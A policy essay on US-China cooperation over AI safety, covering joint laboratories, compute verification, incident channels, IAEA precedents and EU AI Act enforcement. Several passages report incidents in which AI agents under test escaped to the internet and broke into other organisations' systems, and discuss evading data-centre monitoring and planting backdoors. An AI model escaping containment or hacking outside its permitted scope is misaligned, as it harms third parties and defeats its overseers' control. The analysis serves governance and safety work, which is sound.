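Easy copying also makes cheating easier. Both countries would have the base model, and either could run a copy without the other. A secret national project could therefore start from the joint laboratory's latest work and would only have to improve on it a little. By contrast, neither the United States nor Russia could easily run the space station alone.

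Suppose, for illustration, that each country gains 3 from taking part honestly. If it runs a secret project undetected, it gains 4. If its partner finds out, the laboratory collapses, the race resumes and it gains only 1. Cheating then has a lower expected gain than honesty once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. If a secret lead is worth more, the chance of detection has to be much higher to deter cheating.

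| Value of an undetected secret lead | Chance of detection needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 98% |

Goldstein and Salib take seriously the idea that the winner of the race could rule the world, which puts their case near the bottom of the table. The more convincing their warning about the race is, the better inspections would have to be, but they don't propose any.

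Their implied answer is that a secret project could not keep up with a joint laboratory with the best researchers and the most chips. This would be persuasive if both countries put nearly all their AI resources into the laboratory. But private companies make most AI investments in the United States. Other American and Chinese developers would carry on, and one of them might overtake the joint laboratory unless the law stopped it.

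The countries would also start from unequal positions. If the United States had 500,000 AI chips for running models and China had 100,000, an equal split would give each 300,000. China would triple its supply, while the United States would lose 40 percent of its own. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946 partly because it favoured the country that was ahead, whereas this plan would require the leading country to give up its advantage. President Trump has already rejected the idea in general terms. In September 2026 he claimed that the United States led by at least a year, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

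A country with a lead in AI might still take part if it expected to lose that lead soon. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, warns that the American lead in safety tests and safeguards is far from guaranteed. But a government that believes the next year will be decisive has little reason to share its lead.

Goldstein and Salib welcome the flow of ideas between American and Chinese researchers, but some of those ideas would have military uses. Each government could also secretly retrain its own version of the model and remove the safeguards. The laboratory's safety work would then cover the base model but not necessarily the versions that armies used.

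Critics also dispute that there is the kind of race Goldstein and Salib assume. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. It argues that the race narrative has distorted policy in both countries and undermined cooperation. If that is right, the two governments may not need anything as drastic as a merged laboratory. But Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, so the US government, at least, accepts much of Goldstein and Salib's premise but treats it as a reason to compete rather than merge.

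### Safety work that rivals can share

A laboratory that did only safety research would require much less of either country. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a case where sharing served the leading country's own interests. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

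Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which joint AI safety research could harm a participant. It could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that work on shared protocols and on verification (ways to check that another party is keeping an agreement) may be especially suitable for rivals. The other judgements in this table apply their criteria to further kinds of work.

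| Kind of work | Main danger in sharing it | Could rivals share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Small, if researchers develop them on equipment that holds no secrets | Yes |
| Protocols, such as a common format for incident reports | Small | Yes |
| Tests for knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons | The questions may reveal secret or dangerous knowledge | The general approach, but not the questions |
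| Training methods that make models follow instructions | The same methods can make models more useful to an army or a company | Case by case |
| Shared software and data centres | A partner may plant a backdoor | Only with independent checks |

Training methods are the hardest to judge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training, reduced harmful answers but also made models much better products. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests weighing one effect against the other. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can yet measure safety that precisely, and people who want to share a technique may underestimate how much it helps a rival.

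Some information may be less sensitive than governments assume. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in both countries probably already understand how computing power, data and model design affect a model's abilities. Publishing general figures on this would therefore probably not change the balance between them.

The first edition of the Singapore Consensus lists more possible joint projects. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from the United States and China, contributed to it in 2025. It sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Rivals could probably share research on monitoring more easily than research on building systems, which is closest to the companies' products. Risk assessment includes harmless work on statistics and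 some of the most secret tests, so its projects need to be judged one by one.

A joint institution could build on existing scientific ties. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the biggest source of foreign co-authors for Americans. However, Americans write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors, and academic papers seldom require access to unreleased models.

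Sheehan would keep official cooperation modest. He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned. The United States has more experience with frontier safety research, while China has four years' experience of requiring companies to register and test their models. He expects the most important decisions to happen within each country, so the exchange would do more to improve national regulation than to replace it. He also expects the talks to show each side how well the other understands a risk, which is useful even if neither trusts the other's promises.

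### Checking a rival's promises

Parallel efforts may not be enough if either country wants to slow down. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other.

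According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, because China might not pause too. A reliable way to check whether China had paused would remove his stated reason for doubt, though it would not make him want a pause.

The best precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests, but they disagreed about how to check compliance and had not ratified it. The experiment helped to bring the treaty into force, as did a thaw in the Cold War, but the two countries did not ratify it until 1990.

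*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is about applying such lessons to AI. Chinese and Western researchers published it on 24 November 2026 through the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that works on international AI safety. The paper looks at past cooperation between the two countries and discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. For example, "this data centre did not train a model above the agreed size in March" is specific enough to verify, while "we develop AI responsibly" is too vague.

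The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Other proposals give an idea of what each might involve:

- **Oversight** could include inspectors, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. It needs little new technology, but a government could mislead inspectors or intimidate staff.
- **Proof** could rely on cryptography. Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on private data and show its rival that the result is correct without revealing the data.
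- **Infrastructure** could include monitoring equipment in data centres. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes recording the traffic between computers and then rerunning some of the work to see whether it matches what the owner declared. Each side would supply computers that it trusts for this, and they would compare the results.

Shih and colleagues caution that some of the methods are more mature than others. Finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research and testing, and help from governments and companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic, finding that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology, though some would need major investment. Checking compliance with rules on AI development in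 data centres could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

Data centres are harder to check than missile silos because the same building can be used for both permitted and forbidden work. War on the Rocks compares them to biotechnology facilities, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector who looks closely enough to tell the difference may also learn commercial secrets. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system.

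A secret data centre is another danger. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study based on open sources suggests that outsiders could detect a site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By a rough calculation, 10,000 H100s running at typical efficiency perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 operations, the limit in Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project, but only about two months to match the computing power thought to have trained GPT-4.

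A site just small enough to hide could not train a new frontier model from scratch in a useful time, but it could improve a model its owners already had. The joint laboratory would make this kind of cheating easier, because both countries would have the laboratory's models.

The estimate also rests on a single study, and *How to Catch a GPU* warns that researchers have not looked closely enough at deliberate concealment. The paper also does not work out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what they would do after finding a violation, which better sensors cannot settle.

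### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two governments have moved more slowly than the researchers. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the May summit between Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the United States had issued no matching statement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the talks began shortly before Xi visited Washington in September. Biden administration officials had held an earlier round in Geneva in May 2024.

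By then both countries had reasons to worry about their own developers. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists incidents that summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests.

At the end of the September summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on a further dialogue in November. Trump said at the same time that the United States would not slow down. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, had recommended a joint presidential statement on the need to gain time for safety work, but the two sides published separate accounts of the summit.

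The incident channel that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had discussed was not yet operational by mid-November, and officials still relied mostly on direct contact (VOA, 2026, citing Reuters). Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, had described it in September as little more than an open line between the two men. They also lead their countries' trade talks, so a breakdown over tariffs or chips could damage the channel when it was needed most.

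IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a more structured dialogue, with a coordinating group and separate teams for different kinds of risk. The teams would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, who would also review incidents afterwards. An engineer who discovered an escaped AI agent would know whom to call, and each country would need only a small permanent staff.

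On 10 November Bessent raised expectations for the next summit, in Shenzhen, China. He said the two countries expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said nobody should have illusions about their differences.

Five days later the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates agreed to protect AI supply chains. The ten countries promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and against economic coercion and "non-market policies", a common American complaint about China. Asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive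 groupings. On 16 November the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which China condemned.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would verify the other's compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

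Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. When an interviewer asked what minimal safeguards would involve, Trump said they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's Romanian news article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

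In the days after the meeting, the two sides announced results that did not include the exchange of test methods Bessent had expected. Their officials may still arrange it, since Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But seven months of summits had produced no joint body with staff, a budget or a research programme.

### What each government wants from international bodies

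In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said the technology needed watching. His government voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI and is leaving many international organisations. It has been more willing to work with a few partners on supply chains and model testing, and to deal directly with Xi. Trump's objection does not strictly rule out a joint research laboratory, since it would not be a regulator. But his refusal to share a technological lead would limit what the laboratory could study.

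China says AI should benefit all humanity and favours bodies open to every country. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hopes to host in Shanghai. This position also suits China's interests, because China is outside the American-led groups and a body with many developing countries as members would be more likely to discuss access to technology than limits on Chinese companies.

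The disagreement is partly about chips. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Sheehan would refuse to trade chip exports for Chinese promises on safety, because he thinks half-hearted safety work would be useless. He may be right about research, which depends on real effort. But a country could keep a narrow promise that others can check, such as reporting incidents, even if it made the promise only to get something in return.

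### Who should join first?

Founders could begin with American allies, with every willing country, or with the United States and China.

| First members | What the institution gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Allies only | Easier sharing of secret tests; most leading developers are in the United States | Access to Chinese developers; China's trust in the results |
| All willing countries | Broader legitimacy; experts in more languages and local risks | Speed and secrecy; perhaps the United States |
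| The two leaders first | The developers of almost all frontier models; a way to check whether the rival is slowing down | A voice for everyone else; stability when relations between the two worsen |

An institution made up of allies would be the easiest to start, because its members already share some intelligence and test models together. Six of the ten countries behind the San Francisco Declaration also belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. This overlap would help with security, but it could also convince Beijing that safety research is another way to hold China back.

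Leaving out China would matter in other countries too, because an institution that could study only American models would miss systems that many people rely on. According to Yang, Chinese models handled a minority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in February 2026 but a majority by September. In what OpenRouter calls the Global South, they handled about two thirds. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, however, and does not represent all AI use.

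Opening the institution to every willing country would avoid this problem if China joined. It would also include people who are affected by AI but whose countries have no frontier developers. However, Trump's attitude to UN bodies suggests the United States might stay out. A large membership would also make dangerous findings harder to handle, so the institution would probably have to focus on public research and common methods.

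Starting with the United States and China makes most sense if the aim is to slow dangerous development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose that the two countries lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Neither country could safely accept such limits unless the other did. But the proposal requires binding rules with verification, a much bigger commitment than joint research. The two countries might also agree on weak safeguards that suited their own companies, and other countries would have little say.

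Different kinds of work can have different members. Allies could share secret weapons tests, the United States and China could run an incident channel, and a larger group could develop public test methods. Singapore is well placed to connect these efforts because it belongs to the network of safety institutes, signed the supply-chain declaration and hosted the scientists who wrote the Singapore Consensus.

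Verification research would be a good place for the United States and China to start. A small data centre in Singapore could hold ordinary chips and public models, and teams from both countries could install monitoring equipment and try to evade it. Neither country would have to reveal its best models, and both would know how the equipment worked before anyone proposed using it in an agreement. Under the November chip rules, however, Chinese researchers might need the US government's permission to use the chips remotely.

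## What can a research body not do without the force of law?

Unless a law or treaty gives it further powers, a joint institution cannot compel developers to open their models to inspection or report accidents. It also cannot stop the release of a dangerous model or penalise a company that ignores its findings. A laboratory in Singapore, for example, could prove that a monitoring device for data centres works, but it could not make anyone install one.

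### Who holds these powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer for refusing access to a model as well as for breaking the safety rules. However, developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

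According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills on the subject, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress.

Some US states have acted on their own. Under California's SB 53, large developers usually have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not give state officials a right to test the models. Illinois has an audit law, and audits can bring in outside experts without a large public testing agency. Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditors to keep them independent.

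In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia voluntarily committed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to Lee and Hedlin, it also does not require companies to report to regulators. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report AI incidents to the government, but it is not a regulator, and somebody else would have to make its recommendations binding.

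| | Access to models | Incident reports | Stopping a release | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compulsory on request | Compulsory for serious incidents | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Voluntary | Compulsory for critical incidents | No power | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Voluntary | No power | None |
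| Joint research body with no law behind it | Voluntary | Voluntary | No power | None |

China's government has broad authority over its technology companies. Lee and Hedlin write that its internet regulator recently demanded safety tests and protection against loss of control, and that officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But many of the most experienced technical experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its records. A joint institution would face a similar problem, because its experts would work outside the bodies that hold legal powers.

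### What the EU has done with its powers

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the Commission had questioned about ten companies on safety and about twenty on copyright, including some from China. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the companies also received guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

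Over the summer, several developers had disclosed that AI models under test had reached the open internet and broken into other organisations' computers. In early November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had happened and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A legal duty to report cannot produce information the company does not have. Better monitoring tools might provide it, and developing them is a job for researchers.

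The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The EU had not yet fined either company.

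The law may also not cover these accidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official said the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model got out and affected the European market. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to legal fights (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Bloomberg's sources suggest instead treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

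A joint laboratory could study failures during testing without waiting for a court to decide what the Act covers, but only if the companies let it in.

A research body can measure how common a harmful AI product is, but it cannot ban it. On 2 December an EU ban took effect on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. The law works faster when nobody disputes the harm, and legislators did not need an international research programme to decide that these products should be illegal.

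### The enforcement objection

Some people who want binding limits on AI see a CERN for AI as a distraction. They argue that governments mainly lack the will to enforce rules, which more research will not give them. They also doubt that governments would build a laboratory that could help. In Europe it would probably be a new developer several generations behind the American companies. Merging the leading companies and pausing everyone else's work would do more for safety, but hardly anyone expects the companies to accept this. These critics would rather have governments agree on "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, and then create an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA.

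In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel Prize winners, called for an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that the call did not specify the red lines. An earlier statement had suggested banning AI that copies itself, seeks power or carries out cyberattacks on its own. Governments were far from such an agreement in December 2026. Scher and colleagues would go further and halt the development of dangerous capabilities.

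The lack of legal force is a convincing objection to replacing the law with a joint laboratory, because developers could ignore the laboratory's findings. It is less convincing if the laboratory works alongside the law. Ministers have limited time, but a science ministry can fund research while diplomats negotiate a treaty.

Red lines also need research. Suppose a treaty bans autonomous cyberattacks, and a developer's model that was told to attack a simulated company attacks a real one because the test was badly configured. Diplomats could settle whether an unintended attack breaks the treaty, but they would still need a way to test which models are capable of such an attack.

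Those who want red lines first also cite history, and some of it supports them. The EU, for example, passed the AI Act before it had settled every technical threshold. But the IAEA gained its strongest powers later. Governments founded it in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for most of its inspections today.

### What the IAEA can inspect

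The IAEA has two jobs, which are often confused in proposals for an AI version. It writes safety standards for reactors and sends experts to review reactors when a country invites it, but national regulators license the reactors and can shut them down. It also checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors doing this work count the uranium at a power station, but they don't judge whether the reactor could melt down. People who want an "IAEA for AI" to prevent accidents are often thinking of powers that belong to national regulators.

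A country does not open its nuclear sites to full inspection by joining the agency. The legal basis usually has several parts:

1. The country joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections.
2. It signs an agreement with the IAEA that covers all its nuclear material.
3. It makes domestic rules that require plant operators to keep records and admit inspectors, and tells the agency what material it has and where.
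4. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the records, and leave seals and cameras behind.
5. If the agency's board finds that the country has broken the agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not have to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though each has offered some civilian sites. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but never joined the treaty, and they allow inspections only at particular sites. An AI agency on similar terms would exempt the United States and China, and so have almost no frontier developers to inspect.

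Inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium, parts of it at a complex they had been inspecting for years. In 1997 governments responded to this weakness in the inspection rules with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces and soil. It applies only in countries that choose to bring it into force, as more than 140 have.

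In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted, but efforts to enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed. When inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency reported the country to the UN Security Council in 1993, which urged it to cooperate. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that year but left in 2003, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

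A country can withdraw the access it has given inspectors, as Iran did. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, its parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors could then no longer verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

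The IAEA's record is better than these cases suggest, since its inspectors verify nuclear material in most of the world without a crisis. But even a treaty-based inspectorate can only report what it finds, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions. A research laboratory would be in a weaker position than the IAEA was with North Korea, because a developer could refuse to admit the laboratory's scientists without breaking any agreement.

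### A registry of accidents

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists responded to the summer's incidents with *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which proposed a body between a laboratory and an inspectorate. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. In *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries.

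The scientists want developers to start by cutting off internet access for models with hacking skills. Many useful tasks require that access, so they also want an international body to set standards for providing it more safely. The standards would cover alignment as well as containment, which limits what a model can reach. Companies would have to report containment failures to the body, which would keep a record of them, and the public would eventually learn about them.

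Without new laws, a research body could write the standards and keep the registry, but it could not make anyone report. The letter says that companies "must" report but does not name a law that would oblige them. As the news site Arab48 (2026) points out, publishing the letter gives the body no authority over any company.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, told the broadcaster ABC that the body's main value would be in sharing information and overseeing incidents. He compared this to air crash investigations, from which the whole industry learns. He added that international reporting does not require every country to have the same regulations.

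Aviation shows that countries can share accident findings while keeping their own laws and regulators, but it also shows how much law a reporting system may need. The 1944 Chicago Convention requires the country where an international flight crashes to open an inquiry. National laws then give investigators access to the wreckage and flight recorders, so they do not have to negotiate with the airline. The investigators share their conclusions with other countries. A registry for AI incidents could also work with different national laws, but many countries would need to have such a law.

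Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. According to CNA, he argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not evidence of a threat to human existence (see also Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). His diagnosis is plausible, and the signatories accept that the incidents can be seen as lapses in ordinary cybersecurity. But engineers in other industries deal with such failures through common standards and accident reports, which is roughly what the signatories propose. His view is therefore a better argument against an emergency treaty on extinction than against a registry.

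Virkkunen told Reuters a few days before the letter came out that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. If she is right, Europe needs to enforce its law more than it needs a new body. But she said in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, which weakens her claim. European law also has little power over accidents that affect only people outside Europe. In August, Cakirtekin (2026) reported in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* that Virkkunen had also stressed the need for international cooperation, so she does not seem to think the Act can do everything on its own.

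Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had talked to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*.

### A good method that few developers use

Research and law both reduce accidents, but they do so in different ways. The following numbers are invented. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year. Researchers find a good containment method that cuts the risk to 5 percent for any developer that uses it. The average risk then depends on the uptake, meaning the share of developers that use the method:

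average risk = 10% − (uptake × reduction in risk)

If 60 percent of developers adopt the good method voluntarily, the average risk is 10 − (0.6 × 5), or 7 percent. If a law raises uptake to 95 percent, the average risk falls to 5.25 percent. But if researchers have found only a weak method, which cuts the risk to 9 percent, the same law lowers the average risk only from 9.4 to 9.05 percent.

| Method | Uptake | Average risk |
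|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| Good | 60% | 7% |
| Good | 95% | 5.25% |
| Weak | 60% | 9.4% |
| Weak | 95% | 9.05% |

The law reduces the average by 1.75 percentage points when the method is good but by only 0.35 points when it is weak, so better research makes the law more valuable. Wider uptake also makes the research more valuable, since replacing the weak method with the good one reduces the average by 2.4 points at 60 percent uptake and by 3.8 points at 95 percent.

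Governments rarely have to choose between funding research and passing a law, because the two draw on different resources. On these numbers, a government that did have to choose might prefer research, because a good method needs only 19 percent uptake to match a weak one that nearly everyone uses.

The example also doesn't account for which developers refuse the safety method. If they are the most careless ones, voluntary uptake of 60 percent leaves more risk than the table shows, and a law that covers them is more valuable.

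An average can also be falsely reassuring. With 20 developers and independent accidents, the chance of at least one accident in the year is about 77 percent if 60 percent of developers use the good method, and still about 66 percent if 95 percent do. If a single accident could be catastrophic, neither figure is acceptable. Governments would then need a much better method or fewer developers, which is why plans such as MAGIC would give one project a legal monopoly.

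### When the law fails too

A defender of voluntary cooperation can reply that no real law will reach 95 percent uptake. In June 2025 Virkkunen said the EU might have to delay parts of the AI Act if technical standards were not ready in time. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2025) reports that industry was pressing for an automatic delay and that the Trump administration was pressing the EU to drop the code of practice for AI developers. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

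Even a law that takes effect on time needs people to enforce it. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They would have to examine models that companies spend billions developing. Politics can also hold them back. Bloomberg expects the planned investigations to increase tension with Trump, who accuses the EU of targeting American companies. In November, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

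Companies sometimes act without a legal order. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was strengthening the security of its tests, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Private pressure can also spread a standard. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies wrote common security rules for shops that handle card payments and enforce them through contracts. A shop that breaks the rules may have to pay penalties or stop taking cards. Cloud providers or insurers could similarly demand safety standards from AI developers, although the largest developers might own their data centres or do without insurance.

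Such pressure is weaker where the harm falls on strangers or where caution would let a competitor get ahead. The Irish Times reports that some AI companies have asked governments to regulate them so that AI does not become too capable for the companies to control. They probably asked because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

A poorly enforced law can still be worth having. If it raised uptake of the good method only from 60 to 70 percent, the average risk in the example would fall from 7 to 6.5 percent. The EU's enforcement has also had modest results so far. Four months after its powers began, the EU had fined nobody over the incidents, but OpenAI and Anthropic had answered its questions, which a research body could not have required them to do.

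The greater danger is a law that locks in a weak method and leaves developers little reason to adopt a better one. The technical part of the law therefore needs to change faster than the rest.

### Rules that rely on scientists

Steam boilers are an early example of a technical body relying on governments to enforce its rules. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules two years later, and other states wrote different ones, which caused problems for manufacturers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then published a common code. The society could not force anyone to follow it, but states and cities wrote it into their laws, and the engineers still revise it every two years.

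An AI law could refer to tests in much the same way:

1. The legislature requires developers to pass an approved containment test before they connect a model with hacking skills to the internet.
2. An international scientific body writes the test and revises it every six months.
3. The national regulator has 60 days to reject a revision. If it does nothing, the new test takes effect.
4. The regulator checks that developers have passed the test and penalises those that have not.
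5. Developers report accidents to the regulator, which passes the technical details to the scientific body for the next revision.

The third step exists because legislatures are wary of letting a foreign organisation rewrite their laws, and in some countries the constitution may not allow it. American states usually adopt a particular edition of a technical code and have to act again to adopt the next one. That protects democratic control but can leave an old edition in force for years. A regulator's right to reject changes is a compromise, though a company that dislikes a new test will lobby the regulator to reject it.

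The scientific body could keep some test questions secret to stop developers from training their models on them, but it would then need trustworthy staff in every country that ran the test.

Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent experts can warn the AI Office that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, and the Commission can then use its power to evaluate the model. According to Punto Informatico, the AI Office followed the panel's advice when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring. The panel cannot fine anyone, but it can warn a regulator that can. A joint institution could do the same for several regulators at once.

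China may have another starting point. Lee and Hedlin describe an early framework from the developer Z.ai and Concordia that sorts models into three zones. Developers can release the weights of green models. Yellow models need a gradual release, access for approved researchers, or hosting on the company's own servers while experts assess the weights. Red models stay unreleased until a review is complete. A scientific body could define the zones and leave each government to decide what happens to a company that releases a red model.

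Law can also help a research body by protecting people who report to it from punishment. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The arrangement does not cover crimes or accidents. AI developers could report near misses to a joint institution on similar terms. Waiving penalties would encourage them to report only if regulators could otherwise penalise them, so the arrangement would work better in the EU than under the White House accord.

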